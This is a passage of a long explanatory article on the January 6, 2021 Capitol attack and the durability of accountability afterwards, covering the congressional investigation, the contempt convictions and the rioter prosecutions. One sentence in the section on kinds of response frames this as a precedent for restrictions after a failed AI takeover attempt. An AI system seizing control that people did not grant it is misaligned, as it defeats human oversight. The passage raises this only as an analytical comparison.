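# The aftermath of the January 6, 2021 Capitol attack and how long accountability lasted

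## The attack of January 6, 2021, and the ways of responding to it

On January 6, 2021, supporters of President Donald Trump attacked the United States Capitol in Washington, D.C., while the House of Representatives and the Senate were meeting there to count the electoral votes that would make Joe Biden president. Biden had defeated Trump in the November 2020 election. The crowd broke into the building and stopped the count for several hours. Police cleared the Capitol by mid-evening, and Congress finished the count by the morning of January 7. Biden took office two weeks later.

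### What Congress does at the electoral count

Americans elect their president through electors. Voters in each state choose as many electors as the state has members of Congress, and voters in the District of Columbia choose three, for a total of 538. A candidate needs 270 to win. Each state's governor issues a certificate naming its electors, who vote in December and send their votes under seal to Congress. The last step is the electoral count, which Congress holds in a joint session on January 6.

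The Congressional Research Service's *Joint Session of Congress for Counting Electoral Votes for President* (2024) describes this session in the form it has had since 2022. Most of the procedure it describes is ceremonial. The vice president, who is also president of the Senate, opens the certificates state by state and hands them to four members of Congress, the tellers. They read out the votes and add them up, and the vice president announces the total. Members may object in writing to a state's votes. The chambers then separate, debate and vote, and Congress excludes the votes only if a majority in each chamber agrees. Congress has not excluded any votes this way since the late nineteenth century.

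The vice president announces a result that others have already decided. Richard Nixon in 1961 and Al Gore in 2001 each presided over the count of an election he had lost and declared his opponent the winner. But an 1887 statute still governed the session in 2021, and its loose wording allowed Trump's lawyers to argue that a vice president could do more than announce the result.

### The pressure on the vice president

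Trump said that fraud had cost him the election. In her *Foreword* to the House January 6 committee's final report, Vice Chair Liz Cheney wrote that his own campaign officials, Justice Department appointees and White House lawyers had told him this was false. Courts threw out about sixty lawsuits. The committee found that by the day of the count, no court had reversed a state's result or cast doubt on it, and no state legislature had agreed to appoint different electors. Trump's remaining way to overturn the result was through Vice President Mike Pence.

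Rival electoral votes would make it easier for Pence to refuse Biden's. On December 14, groups of Trump supporters in several states that Biden had won met, called themselves electors and voted for Trump. The lawyer Kenneth Chesebro had proposed a similar plan for Wisconsin in November, in case a court or legislature later sided with Trump. He cited Hawaii, where two slates of electors had both voted in 1960, but it was a poor precedent. According to the Congressional Research Service, a recount in Hawaii had moved the state from Nixon to John F. Kennedy, and the state had then certified Kennedy's electors. Nixon, who was presiding over the count, proposed accepting them, and nobody objected. In 2020 no recount had moved any of the disputed states to Trump and no governor had certified his substitute electors, so their papers never came before the joint session.

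Another lawyer, John Eastman, told Pence that he could either reject Biden's votes outright or declare a ten-day recess for state legislatures to re-examine the results, according to The Chronicle's *Jan. 6 Panel Makes Case That Trump Put Pence's Life in Danger*. Witnesses told the committee that the Constitution and the 1887 statute allowed neither. Trump kept pressing Pence in private meetings and in public. "Do it Mike, this is a time for extreme courage!" he wrote on Twitter at 8:17 on the morning of the count, as quoted in WHYY's *Jan. 6 report blames Trump, aims to prevent return to power*. By the time the session opened at 1 p.m., Pence had announced that he would do neither of the things Eastman proposed.

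### The rally and the breach

In December Trump had called his supporters to Washington, promising a "wild" protest, and tens of thousands came to hear him speak near the White House. The fullest timeline of what followed is the House January 6 committee's *Analysis of the Attack*. About 28,000 people went through the Secret Service's metal detectors, and agents confiscated 269 knives or blades and 242 canisters of pepper spray. Others stayed outside. Cassidy Hutchinson, a White House aide, testified that she had heard thousands refused screening because they did not want to give up weapons. In his speech Trump asked the crowd to make itself heard "peacefully and patriotically", and towards the end he said that people who did not "fight like hell" would not have a country any more. Then he directed them to the Capitol.

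The attack began before Trump had finished speaking. The Proud Boys, a far-right group, had skipped the rally and marched to the Capitol with 200 to 300 members and associates. In the late morning they passed the Peace Circle, where Pennsylvania Avenue meets the Capitol grounds. One police officer was guarding the fence there. They came back at 12:49 p.m. Four minutes later a man who had just been talking to one of their leaders broke through the outer barrier, and within another minute the crowd had knocked officers down and was running towards the building. Trump stopped speaking at about 1:10, and his audience's shortest route to the Capitol led through the gap.

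City police held the crowd on the west side for a time. At 1:49 they declared a riot. At 2:13 Dominic Pezzola, a Proud Boy from New York, smashed a Senate window with a riot shield he had taken from an officer, and people climbed in and opened the doors from inside. Pence and the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, left their chambers at about the same time. One of the first men inside asked a police officer where "they" were counting the votes. Police retook the Senate entrance at 2:43 and lost it again five minutes later.

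Outside, people chanted "Hang Mike Pence!" During the attack, Trump posted that Pence had lacked the courage to do what was needed, and the committee showed video of a rioter reading the message aloud, according to Lawfare, a legal publication. Trump was watching on television. The Arizona Daily Star reported that 187 minutes passed between the end of his speech and his first attempt to send the crowd home, which puts that attempt at about 4:15 p.m.

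Figures for the harm differ, mostly because they measure different things. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, counted 2,000 to 2,500 people inside the building, assaults on at least 174 police officers, and seven deaths in its seventh report on the attack, published in February 2023, according to the Virginia television station 13News Now. The Justice Department counted more than 140 assaulted officers from the Capitol and city forces and over $2.8 million in property damage, according to The Washington Informer. CBS News reported an earlier GAO count of $1.5 million in damage and about 114 officers reporting injuries, in the Capitol Police alone. Totals that include new security measures exceed $30 million.

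Deaths are even harder to count. Four members of the crowd died that day. A police officer fatally shot Ashli Babbitt, two people died of heart conditions, and one died of amphetamine intoxication. Officer Brian Sicknick, whom rioters had attacked with pepper spray, died the next day after two strokes, and four other officers who had responded to the attack killed themselves within seven months. The total is five without the suicides and nine with all of them. The GAO's total is seven.

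### A failed attempt to keep power

The Japan Times (2022) summed up the committee's case as one of violence that Trump incited "in a failed attempt to hold onto power". The word "attempt" needs some defence, because stopping the count for an afternoon could not have kept Trump in office. Under the Twentieth Amendment, his term ended on January 20 whatever Congress did on January 6. Delay could help him only if some states then replaced Biden's electors with his. Eastman's ten-day recess was meant to allow this, and Trump's message to the crowd during the attack had the same aim. He wrote that Pence should have given the states a chance to certify "a corrected set of facts".

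Some of the attackers had the same aim. Jason Dolan of the Oath Keepers, an anti-government militia, testified that his group had kept guns in reserve in Virginia to stop Congress from certifying the election. Jeremy Bertino of the Proud Boys admitted in his guilty plea that he had believed storming the Capitol would stop the certification. Many others had no plan and followed the people in front. The committee's evidence is that Trump summoned the crowd, sent it to the Capitol and did not call it off for three hours. Whether he intended the break-in is a separate question. The case for calling the whole effort an attempt to keep power does not depend on the answer, because the pressure on Pence already had that aim.

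The effort to overturn the election failed because particular people refused to go along with it and the police regained the building. Cheney wrote that none of this had been certain, and that nobody knows what would have happened if the Justice Department had declared the election corrupt, as Trump had asked. Michael Luttig, a conservative former federal judge who had advised Pence, testified to the committee that if Pence had obeyed Trump, the result would have been "tantamount to a revolution", The Dispatch reported.

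### Riot, insurrection or coup attempt

The police used the word "riot" at 1:49, and people still use it to describe the day without taking a position on its purpose. The House January 6 committee called the word partly true because some of the people who entered had not planned to. The committee itself chose "insurrection" because others had come prepared to fight. Many news organisations, including CBS News and The Chronicle, adopted that word as an ordinary noun. The resolution that set the committee its task had used the harsher phrase "domestic terrorist attack", which the committee's *Executive Summary* repeats.

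Scholars disagree mainly over whether to call the effort to overturn the election a coup. Many historians and political scientists call it an attempted self-coup, meaning an attempt by a leader already in office to stay there unlawfully. Others reject the label, and the dispute continues.

House Republicans' own report, *Security Failures at the United States Capitol on January 6, 2021*, blamed the Capitol's leadership and law enforcement for the building's exposure. That claim is compatible with the other descriptions of the attack, since a badly guarded building can still be the target of an insurrection. The description "peaceful", however, conflicts with the evidence. The Washington Informer quoted a defender of the crowd who spoke of "hundreds of peaceful protestors" and of people who had explored the building and left. Some individuals may well have done that, but the number of assaulted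 officers shows that the event as a whole was not peaceful.

Insurrection and seditious conspiracy are both federal crimes. Seditious conspiracy is an agreement to oppose the government's authority, or the execution of its laws, by force. "Attack" has no such technical meaning, and people who use it are claiming little beyond what the cameras recorded.

### What a president and a court can undo

The United States has two layers of criminal law. The Justice Department prosecutes crimes under laws passed by Congress, and state prosecutors bring cases under their own state's laws. The Capitol stands in the District of Columbia, which belongs to no state, so the Justice Department was responsible for prosecuting the break-in. The pressure on local election officials and the false electors' votes took place in the states, where state law also applied. The distinction between federal and state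 crimes matters because a president can pardon only federal offences.

Suppose a federal court has convicted a man of assaulting a police officer and sentenced him to six years.

A commutation shortens a prisoner's sentence and may free him at once, but the conviction stands. A pardon goes further by forgiving the offence and ending its legal penalties, though it does not erase the fact of the conviction. The president can grant either without the approval of a judge or Congress.

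Only a court can vacate a conviction. Doing so cancels the conviction itself, as if the court had never entered a judgment, whereas a pardon ends the punishment but leaves the conviction in place. Prosecutors might then be able to try the defendant again after a conviction is vacated, unless the court also dismisses the case with prejudice, which bars them from ever filing the same charges. After a dismissal without prejudice, they may file the charges again.

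### Four kinds of response

After an attack like this, a country can try to establish the facts by taking testimony, collecting documents and publishing a finding about who did what. It can punish people with prison, civil damages or the loss of a lawyer's licence, and private companies can punish them by refusing them services or money. It can bar people from office, and the Constitution provides two ways to do so. The Senate may disqualify an official it has convicted after an impeachment, and the Fourteenth Amendment, adopted after the Civil War, excludes people who swore an oath to the Constitution and then engaged in insurrection. A country can also change its rules or defences, for example by passing a clearer statute for counting electoral votes or guarding the Capitol better.

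The findings, penalties and bars from office together make up accountability because they apply to specific people for what they did, while new rules and defences apply to anyone who tries something similar later.

Someone can undo almost any of these responses, but how many others must agree varies a good deal. A president can end a prison term alone, whereas repealing a statute ordinarily takes both chambers of Congress and the president. The durability of a response is the time from when it takes effect until someone undoes it. People who worry about advanced AI would also want to know how durable restrictions would be after a failed AI takeover attempt, in which an AI system tries to gain control that people did not give it and people stop it. The record for January 6 now covers more than five years, long enough to ask which of the four kinds of response lasted.

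## The congressional investigation

Leaders of both parties considered giving the investigation to outsiders before Congress took it on itself. On February 15, 2021, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi proposed a commission modelled on the one that studied the September 11, 2001 terrorist attacks. Bennie Thompson, the Democrat who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, and John Katko, its senior Republican, agreed on the details in May.

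### The blocked commission

Their bill provided for ten commissioners from outside the federal government, five chosen by each party's leaders in Congress. Democrats would pick the chair and Republicans the vice chair, and both had to approve any subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. The commission had to report by the end of 2021 and would close 60 days later.

House Republican leader Kevin McCarthy had said a week after the attack that a fact-finding commission "would be prudent", and the bill to create one met three of the conditions he had set. But he opposed it on May 18, after Trump and the right-wing House Freedom Caucus had done so. He accused Pelosi of negotiating in bad faith and said the commission should also study other political violence. The next day the House passed the bill by 252 votes to 175, with 35 Republicans in favour.

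Other Republicans argued that prosecutors and existing committees could do the job, and objected that a Democratic chair would have the final say on hiring staff. Some said the inquiry would drag on and distract voters from the party's message in the 2022 midterm elections. The staffing complaint had some merit, but the one about the midterms was weaker because the inquiry's deadline fell more than ten months before the vote.

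The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a delaying tactic that lets a minority block most legislation. On May 28 it got 54, including six from Republicans, with 35 against. Eleven senators were absent, two of them Democrats, so even with every Democrat present the bill would have needed four more Republican votes. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, who had called for a similar commission in February, voted no.

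### Why only two Republicans sat on the select committee

Pelosi fell back on a select committee, a temporary committee with one task, which the House could create without the Senate. The House voted to create it on June 30, 2021, by 222 votes to 190. Only two Republicans voted in favour, Liz Cheney of Wyoming and Adam Kinzinger of Illinois.

The resolution let Pelosi appoint eight members on her own and five in consultation with McCarthy. She appointed Thompson as chair, six other Democrats and Cheney. McCarthy proposed five Republicans, and on July 21 Pelosi rejected two of them, Jim Banks of Indiana and Jim Jordan of Ohio, saying that their statements and actions threatened the integrity of the inquiry. She accepted the other three, including Troy Nehls of Texas. Nehls, like Banks and Jordan, had voted against counting some of Biden's electoral votes, so that vote alone did not disqualify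 anyone.

McCarthy then withdrew all five. Pelosi added Kinzinger, and the committee went ahead with nine members. By withdrawing the three Pelosi had accepted, McCarthy gave up the chance for Trump's defenders to question witnesses, see the evidence early or write a dissent as committee members.

In February 2022 the Republican National Committee censured Liz Cheney and Adam Kinzinger, the two Republicans who stayed on the House committee, for taking part in the investigation. It had never before censured a sitting Republican member of Congress. Kinzinger had already decided not to run again, and Cheney lost her primary that August.

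### Powers and evidence

The House can hand its full subpoena power to a committee, as Judge Patricia Millett explained in *United States of America v. Peter K. Navarro* (2026), a ruling of the federal appeals court in Washington. The 2021 resolution let Thompson issue subpoenas without any Republican's consent, which the chair of the blocked commission could not have done. But the committee could not punish anyone who ignored a subpoena. It had to report the refusal to the full House. If the House voted to hold the witness in contempt of Congress, a misdemeanour, the case went to the Justice Department's prosecutor for the District of Columbia.

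Over 18 months the committee interviewed more than a thousand people and collected more than a million documents. It divided the work among colour-coded teams. One traced the money that Trump's campaign and its allies had raised through claims of election fraud, another studied the pressure on officials, and others investigated the rally's organisers, the extremist groups, and the failures of police and intelligence agencies.

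The committee also withheld its material from prosecutors for much of that time. The Justice Department asked for interview transcripts in April 2022 and again in June, when it pointed out that the seditious conspiracy trial of five Proud Boys had been delayed until the end of the year, partly because neither side wanted to start without the transcripts. Thompson said he would not give prosecutors full access before the committee had finished. The committee began sharing some material that summer and turned over the rest in December.

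### The hearings and the report

The committee's public hearings began in July 2021 with testimony from four police officers who had fought the crowd. The committee held nine more hearings between June and October 2022, and about 20 million people watched the first of these on television. Most of the hearings covered one part of Trump's effort to stay in power, such as the fraud claims, the pressure on Pence, state officials and the Justice Department, or the role of extremist groups. They combined live testimony with clips from recorded interviews. Many of the witnesses were Republicans who had worked for Trump. William Barr, his former attorney general, said he had told Trump that the fraud claims were nonsense.

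At the October hearing, the members voted to subpoena Trump himself. He sued to block the subpoena and never testified. The committee withdrew it in late December, as it was about to expire with the Congress that had created it. Five House Republicans, including McCarthy and Jordan, had also ignored subpoenas. The committee referred four of them to the House Ethics Committee, which never sanctioned them.

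The final report, more than 800 pages long, appeared on December 22, 2022. It named Trump as the central cause of the attack and found that he knew he had lost when he pressed Pence, state officials and the Justice Department to change the result. It recommended, among other things, a clearer law for the electoral count and a formal way to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment's ban on officials who engage in insurrection holding office again.

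Three days earlier the members had voted unanimously to recommend that the Justice Department prosecute Trump on four grounds:

- obstructing an official proceeding, namely the electoral count
- conspiracy to defraud the United States
- conspiracy to make a false statement
- inciting or assisting an insurrection, or giving aid or comfort to one

In December 2022, the House committee also recommended charging the lawyer John Eastman with obstruction and conspiracy to defraud the United States. Such a referral has no legal force, and Adam Schiff, a committee member, called it symbolic. By then a special counsel, a prosecutor with some independence from the Justice Department's leaders, had been running the federal investigation for a month. Trump's indictment in August 2023 included obstruction and conspiracy to defraud but not insurrection, which the committee had recommended.

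### Objections and replies

Republicans objected most to the committee's membership. No member defended Trump, so nobody asked his accusers hostile questions, and viewers saw excerpts that the committee had chosen. The committee's defenders reply that Republicans had rejected a commission on which they would have held half the seats, and had then given up three seats on the committee that replaced it. This answers the charge that Democrats shut Republicans out, but it does less to address the concern about accuracy, because evidence is weaker when no opponent has tested it, regardless of who caused the opponent's absence.

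Cassidy Hutchinson, a White House aide, testified publicly in June 2022 that a colleague had told her Trump lunged for the steering wheel of his car when agents refused to drive him to the Capitol. The committee did not interview the driver until November. He said in private that he had not seen Trump lunge for the wheel, but he confirmed that Trump had kept asking to go to the Capitol. A sceptical member would probably have pressed to hear from the driver before the story was televised. The committee's main findings rest instead on Trump's public messages, documents, and the sworn testimony of several people who had wanted him to win.

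The Republican National Committee also argued in court that the January 6 committee was unlawful because it had nine members instead of thirteen, none of them chosen by McCarthy. In May 2022, federal judge Timothy Kelly, a Trump appointee, rejected that argument and deferred to the House's reading of its own resolution.

Some of the committee's own staff also complained that Cheney had focused the report too much on Trump at the expense of other subjects. Its eight main chapters concentrate on him and the people who helped him, while much of the work on police and intelligence failures, drawn from more than a dozen agencies, went into an appendix. House Republicans wrote their own report on those failures.

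### Steve Bannon's conviction

Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist for part of 2017, was a private citizen by 2020. According to The Irish Times' *US supreme court clears way for dismissal of case* (2026), the committee found that he spoke to Trump at least twice on the day before the attack and told his podcast audience that "all hell is going to break loose tomorrow". The committee subpoenaed him in September 2021, but he gave it nothing. He argued that his lawyers had told him to wait until Trump's claims of executive privilege were settled. Executive privilege is a president's right to keep certain communications with advisers confidential.

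A jury convicted Steve Bannon in July 2022 after less than three hours of deliberation, and the judge sentenced him to four months. Fritze (2026) reported in *Supreme Court clears path for Trump's DOJ to dismiss criminal case* that, under the appeals court's precedents, acting on a lawyer's advice was "no defense at all". The Supreme Court refused to keep Bannon out of prison during his appeal, and he served the full term in 2024, leaving a week before Trump won the presidency again.

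In February 2026 the Justice Department, which had prosecuted Bannon, asked the trial court to dismiss the case "in the interests of justice", without elaborating. On April 6 the Supreme Court threw out the appeals court's ruling and sent the case back so that the lower courts could consider the request. The order left the jury's verdict in place, and only the trial judge could set it aside.

The trial judge, Carl Nichols, is another Trump appointee. On August 26 he refused to dismiss Steve Bannon's conviction because prosecutors had not properly explained their motives, but he left them free to try again, according to the Associated Press' *Judge, for now, refuses to dismiss Steve Bannon's conviction* (2026). On November 5 they tried again, this time asking him to vacate the conviction and dismiss the charges with prejudice, Clough (2026) reported in *DOJ Says Bannon Trial Was Unfair In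 Push To Toss Conviction*.

The new filing gave two main reasons, which Mallin quoted in *DOJ again moves to dismiss Steve Bannon's contempt of Congress conviction*. Prosecutors doubted that the trial had been fair, because precedent had stopped Bannon from arguing that he had not broken the law "willfully". They also said the prosecution no longer fitted the administration's priorities. The fairness point raises a real legal question, but dismissing Bannon's case would help only him and leave the precedent in force for the next witness.

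His lawyers do not oppose the motion, so nobody in the courtroom is defending the verdict. KBIA's *Both sides now?* (2026) reported that Bruce Searby, a former federal prosecutor, told NPR an outside lawyer could examine whether the department was acting in bad faith. The department argues that Nichols has no authority to refuse the motion, which was still pending on November 11, 2026.

### Peter Navarro's conviction

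Peter Navarro, a trade adviser in Trump's first White House, had written a book taking credit for a plan to use Pence to delay the count. In February 2022 the committee's lawyers asked whether he would accept a subpoena by email and whether he had a lawyer. He answered within three minutes, before seeing the subpoena: "Yes. No counsel. Executive privilege." The committee offered to let him raise his privilege claims question by question, and President Biden had declined to assert any privilege, but Navarro produced no documents and did not appear.

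A jury convicted Peter Navarro in September 2023 on two counts of contempt of Congress after a two-day trial. He served four months in a Miami prison and spoke at the Republican National Convention within hours of his release in July 2024.

Navarro is back in the White House as a senior counsellor, and the Justice Department also stopped defending his conviction. It asked the judges to appoint an outside lawyer to argue its former position, according to Roll Call's *Navarro argues contempt of Congress conviction at appeals court* (2025). Only Navarro's lawyer argued at the hearing that December. On July 21, 2026, the three judges, all appointed by Democratic presidents, unanimously upheld the conviction. Millett wrote that only a president or someone he designates can invoke executive privilege, and that Navarro had not shown that Trump had done so for this subpoena. The court also held that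 a witness's mistaken belief that privilege excuses them is no defence, according to Just Security's *The Scope of Executive Privilege*.

The two cases took different courses because Bannon and the Justice Department asked for his case to be dismissed, while Navarro wanted a court to declare that he had been right. *Appeals court upholds White House adviser Peter Navarro's contempt of Congress convictions* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that his new lawyer, until recently an official in Trump's Justice Department, called the defeat "one step in a battle" against the appeals court's precedents. Navarro took the case to the Supreme Court in October, when Trump officials were preparing for possible subpoenas from a Democratic House, according to *Peter Navarro asks Supreme Court to review contempt-of-Congress conviction* (Deese, 2026). If he wins, later witnesses will find it easier to refuse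 congressional subpoenas.

Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro have already served their four-month sentences, so erasing their contempt convictions would be largely symbolic for them. It would matter more to Congress, whose threat to punish a witness works only if the Justice Department is willing to prosecute. Even under Biden, the department prosecuted only some of the people the House held in contempt. It declined to charge Mark Meadows, the last chief of staff of Trump's first term, and Dan Scavino, another aide.

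### The investigations of the investigators

After Republicans won the House in November 2022, a subcommittee led by Barry Loudermilk of Georgia began to examine the select committee's work. The select committee had asked Loudermilk about a Capitol tour he gave the day before the attack. He complained that the committee had not preserved the videos of its interviews. Thompson replied that the transcripts were the official record and that the committee had no duty to archive every recording. Loudermilk's criticism is fair because the committee relied heavily on video clips, but the missing videos do not change what the witnesses said in the transcripts.

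In June 2024 House Republican leaders sided with Bannon in court and said they would withdraw arguments the House had made about how the committee was organised. That December, Loudermilk's interim report recommended that the FBI investigate Cheney for witness tampering, because she had communicated with Hutchinson without Hutchinson's lawyer while the committee was still taking Hutchinson's testimony. Cheney said the report disregarded the truth. Hutchinson said she had approached Cheney herself, after losing trust in a lawyer whom Trump's allies were paying. In September 2025 the House gave Loudermilk a new select subcommittee, with subpoena power, to continue his investigation.

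Trump had said on television that the members of the January 6 committee should go to jail. On January 20, 2025, hours before he left office, Biden granted pre-emptive pardons, which cover uncharged offences, to the committee's members and staff and to the police officers who had testified before it. He wrote that the pardons should not be mistaken for an admission of wrongdoing, but critics still read them that way. Kinzinger and Schiff had said beforehand that they did not want pardons.

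The pardons block federal charges connected with the committee's work, but not state charges, civil suits or a subpoena from Loudermilk. In March 2025 Trump declared the pardons void, saying Biden had signed them with an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature. The Constitution sets out no procedure for cancelling a predecessor's pardon, so the declaration has no practical effect unless prosecutors charge someone and a court accepts it.

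### The surviving record

The committee ceased to exist on January 3, 2023. Its unpublished papers went into the House's archives, which normally stay closed to the public for at least thirty years, although later House majorities can use them, as Loudermilk's did. The Government Publishing Office put the report and hundreds of interview transcripts online, and commercial publishers sold printed editions of the report within weeks. A later Congress can publish a contrary report, and a president can call the committee's a lie, but neither can recall the published copies or the sworn testimony in them.

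## The prosecution of the rioters

The House committee could only recommend criminal charges. The Justice Department had begun filing them the day after the attack and continued for four years. KSAT's *Capitol riot, 3 years later* (2024) called this the largest criminal investigation in American history. The Justice Department's *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Statement on the Second Anniversary* (2023) called it only "one of the largest".

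### Finding the suspects

The police had too few officers to arrest everyone in the building, so most of the crowd went home that evening to places across the country. The FBI then had to identify them from pictures. According to BuzzFeed News' *These Numbers Tell The Story Of Jan. 6* (2022), the public sent more than 300,000 tips in the first year, and investigators used more than 5,000 subpoenas and search warrants. They also seized nearly 2,000 phones and other devices and collected 20,000 hours of video.

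Many suspects had published the evidence themselves. *United States v. Mancuso* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, is a typical example. Someone told the FBI that Adam Mancuso had posted Facebook photos of himself inside the Capitol. Agents looked at more of his pictures, watched his home to confirm that he was the man in them, and then traced him through security footage. The footage showed him entering at about 2:58 p.m., leaving, coming back in and putting on a gas mask in front of a police line. Prosecutors charged him in November 2024, almost four years after the attack.

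Other identifications took nearly as long. The FBI posted numbered photographs of unknown suspects online, and agents identified number 346 as a Virginia man, who was charged in late 2024, according to the Justice Department (2024). Investigators also made mistakes. In June 2021 prosecutors dropped the case against Christopher Kelly of New York, whom a confidential source had reported over his Facebook messages. His lawyer said Kelly had never entered the Capitol.

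Prosecutors mostly did not charge people who crossed the police barriers but stayed outside and hurt nobody. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Matthew Graves, the chief federal prosecutor in Washington, said there were thousands of these people and that his office could have charged them.

### How prosecutors graded the charges

Nearly every defendant faced the same four misdemeanours, and prosecutors added felonies according to what else the person had done. The maximum prison terms were:

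- up to six months for disorderly conduct in the Capitol, or for parading or demonstrating there
- up to one year for entering a restricted area, or for disorderly conduct in one
- up to five years for obstructing police during a civil disorder
- from one to 20 years for assaulting an officer, depending on the violence, the injury and whether the attacker used a weapon
- up to 20 years for obstructing an official proceeding
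- up to 20 years for seditious conspiracy

By January 2025, about 608 people had faced charges of assaulting, resisting or obstructing officers, according to the Justice Department's *48 Months Since the Jan. 6 Attack on U.S. Capitol* (2025). About 174 of them were accused of using a dangerous weapon or causing serious injury. The weapons that prosecutors proved in court included firearms, stun guns, hockey sticks and stolen riot shields.

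### A minor case and a serious one

A former colleague at the Oklahoma City Thunder, a basketball team, recognised Danielle Doyle and told the FBI. She pleaded guilty to parading, the least serious of the usual charges. In October 2021 Judge Trevor McFadden, a Trump appointee, gave her two months' probation, the shortest term anyone had received by the attack's first anniversary. He also fined her $3,000, which prosecutors had not requested. Some judges thought a fine would hurt rioters more than a few days in jail.

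Robert Palmer of Florida threw a wooden plank at police officers, sprayed them with a fire extinguisher and then threw the empty extinguisher at them. In October 2021 he pleaded guilty to assaulting officers with a dangerous weapon, Anchorage Daily News (2022) reported. Under his plea agreement, he could expect a shorter sentence if he accepted responsibility. But after pleading guilty, he suggested in an online appeal for money that he had acted in self-defence, which he later admitted to the judge was false. On December 17, Judge Tanya Chutkan denied him the reduction and sentenced him to 63 months, the longest term in any January 6 case at that point.

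### Pleas, trials and sentences

Prosecutors offered early deals mainly to people who faced only misdemeanours. Of the 174 guilty pleas in the first year, 150 were for misdemeanours. In these deals, prosecutors usually dropped some charges, and the defendant paid $500 in restitution and gave up most rights of appeal. The first trial came in March 2022, when a jury convicted Guy Reffitt of Texas, who had brought a handgun to the Capitol. Other defendants chose a shorter trial in which they agreed to the facts and a judge decided whether those facts amounted to a crime. This kept their right to appeal on the law.

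The table draws on the department's periodic updates. In January 2025, days after Trump returned to office, the department removed its January 2024 update from its website. Judge Emmet Sullivan attached an archived copy to his opinion in the Mancuso case.

| Date | Charged | Pleaded guilty | Convicted at contested trials | Sentenced | Sent to jail or prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 725+ | 165 | 0 | 70 | 31 |
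| January 2023 | 950+ | 484 | 40 | 351 | 192 |
| January 2024 | 1,265+ | 718 | 139 | 749 | 467 |
| January 2025 | 1,583 | 1,009 | 221 | 1,100 | 667 |

The middle two rows include a few cases from the District of Columbia's local court, while the last counts only federal ones. The share of sentenced defendants who went to jail or prison rose from 44 per cent at the end of 2021 to about 61 per cent in 2025, because felony cases took longer to finish. In the last row, another 145 people served their whole term in home detention, and about a quarter received neither incarceration nor home detention.

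By January 2025, guilty pleas, contested trials and 40 trials on agreed facts had led to 1,270 convictions. About two-thirds of the pleas were to misdemeanours only. Most of the remaining 313 defendants still had open cases.

The number of people convicted of assaulting officers is harder to establish. By January 2025, 172 people had pleaded guilty to assault and 69 had pleaded guilty to assault with a dangerous weapon, and the two groups may overlap. The closest figure for trials is in the Justice Department's *40 Months Since the Jan. 6 Attack on the Capitol* (2024), which reports that by May 2024 judges and juries had convicted 82 people of assaulting or obstructing officers during the riot. Together these figures imply at least 250 convictions for assaulting or obstructing police.

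David Dempsey of California received 20 years in August 2024 for attacking officers with improvised weapons and pepper spray, the longest sentence for assault rather than conspiracy.

### The obstruction charge and *Fischer v. United States*

The four misdemeanours applied equally to people who wandered into the Capitol and those who came to stop the electoral count. To distinguish between them, prosecutors used the felony of obstructing an official proceeding. Congress wrote the provision in 2002, after the auditors of Enron, a bankrupt energy company, destroyed documents. One clause punishes anyone who corruptly alters, destroys or conceals a record or object to keep it out of an official proceeding. The next covers anyone who corruptly "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes" one. Prosecutors argued that the count was an official proceeding and that storming the building had obstructed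 it. Jacob Chansley, photographed on the Senate floor in a horned headdress, received 41 months for this offence.

By May 2024 prosecutors had charged more than 355 people with obstructing an official proceeding. Trial judges appointed by presidents of both parties had accepted that the obstruction statute covered the rioters' conduct, but Judge Carl Nichols had not. He held that the statute's second clause required some action involving a document or object, and dismissed the obstruction charge against Joseph Fischer, a former Pennsylvania police officer. Fischer had allegedly urged the crowd to charge and pushed against the police. A divided appeals court reversed Nichols, and Fischer took the case to the Supreme Court.

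On June 28, 2024, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Fischer in *Fischer v. United States*, requiring prosecutors to prove that a defendant had impaired, or tried to impair, the availability or integrity of records, documents or other things used in the proceeding. The justices disagreed over the word "otherwise". Chief Justice John Roberts read it as covering other ways of doing what the statute's first clause describes. He argued that a broader reading would make the first clause pointless and could expose lobbyists and protesters to decades in prison. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in dissent, read "otherwise" as "by any other means". The Congressional Research Service's *Fischer v. United States* (2024) reports that she thought the word "corruptly" already protected lawful protest. The vote did not follow party lines. Ketanji Brown Jackson, a Biden appointee, joined the majority, while Barrett,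 a Trump appointee, wrote for herself and two Obama appointees.

Barrett's reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words better, but Roberts's fits the reason Congress passed the law. The majority called its interpretation only the "most plausible" one. Congress could settle the question by rewriting the clause.

The decision affected about 259 people who had been charged with or convicted of obstruction, all of whom also faced other charges. Of the 126 whose cases were still pending, prosecutors dropped the obstruction charge for about 119 and kept it for seven. The other 133 had already been sentenced, and in about 65 of those cases the department did not oppose cancelling the obstruction count. Without that charge, people who had joined the crowd to stop the vote count but had not attacked police or damaged anything often had only misdemeanours left.

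### The seditious conspiracy trials

Prosecutors charged 18 people with seditious conspiracy, all of them associated with the Oath Keepers or the Proud Boys. Four pleaded guilty and 14 went to trial, where juries convicted ten of that charge and acquitted four of it.

The seditious conspiracy law dates from the Civil War, and prosecutors have rarely used it. They had last won at trial in 1995, against Omar Abdel-Rahman and followers who had planned to bomb New York landmarks. In 2012 a judge threw out the charge against members of the Hutaree, a Michigan militia, because their talk of fighting the government did not prove an agreement to do it. After January 6, prosecutors therefore had to show that at least two people had agreed to use force, in this case to hinder the execution of the laws governing the transfer of power. The plan did not have to succeed, and the conspirators did not have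 to enter the Capitol themselves.

Stewart Rhodes, founder of the Oath Keepers, stayed outside the Capitol during the attack. Enrique Tarrio, who led the Proud Boys, was in Baltimore. Police had arrested him on January 4 for burning a church's Black Lives Matter banner, and a judge had ordered him to leave Washington.

**The Oath Keepers.** Much of the evidence against Rhodes came from his own messages. Two days after the 2020 election he told followers, "We aren't getting through this without a civil war." He spent thousands of dollars on guns and equipment, and members of the group stored weapons at a hotel in Virginia. On January 6 some of them climbed the Capitol steps in a line, each with a hand on the person in front. Four days later a man meeting Rhodes in Texas secretly recorded him saying his only regret was that the group had not brought rifles.

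The defence said the Oath Keepers had come to guard speakers at the rallies and had kept the guns ready in case Trump invoked the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use troops inside the country. Rhodes testified that entering the Capitol had been stupid and that he had not ordered it. No message contained an explicit plan to storm the building, so the jury had to infer an agreement from what members had said and done. In November 2022 it convicted Rhodes and Kelly Meggs, who led the group's Florida members, of seditious conspiracy and acquitted three others of that charge. A second jury convicted four more Oath Keepers of it in January 2023.

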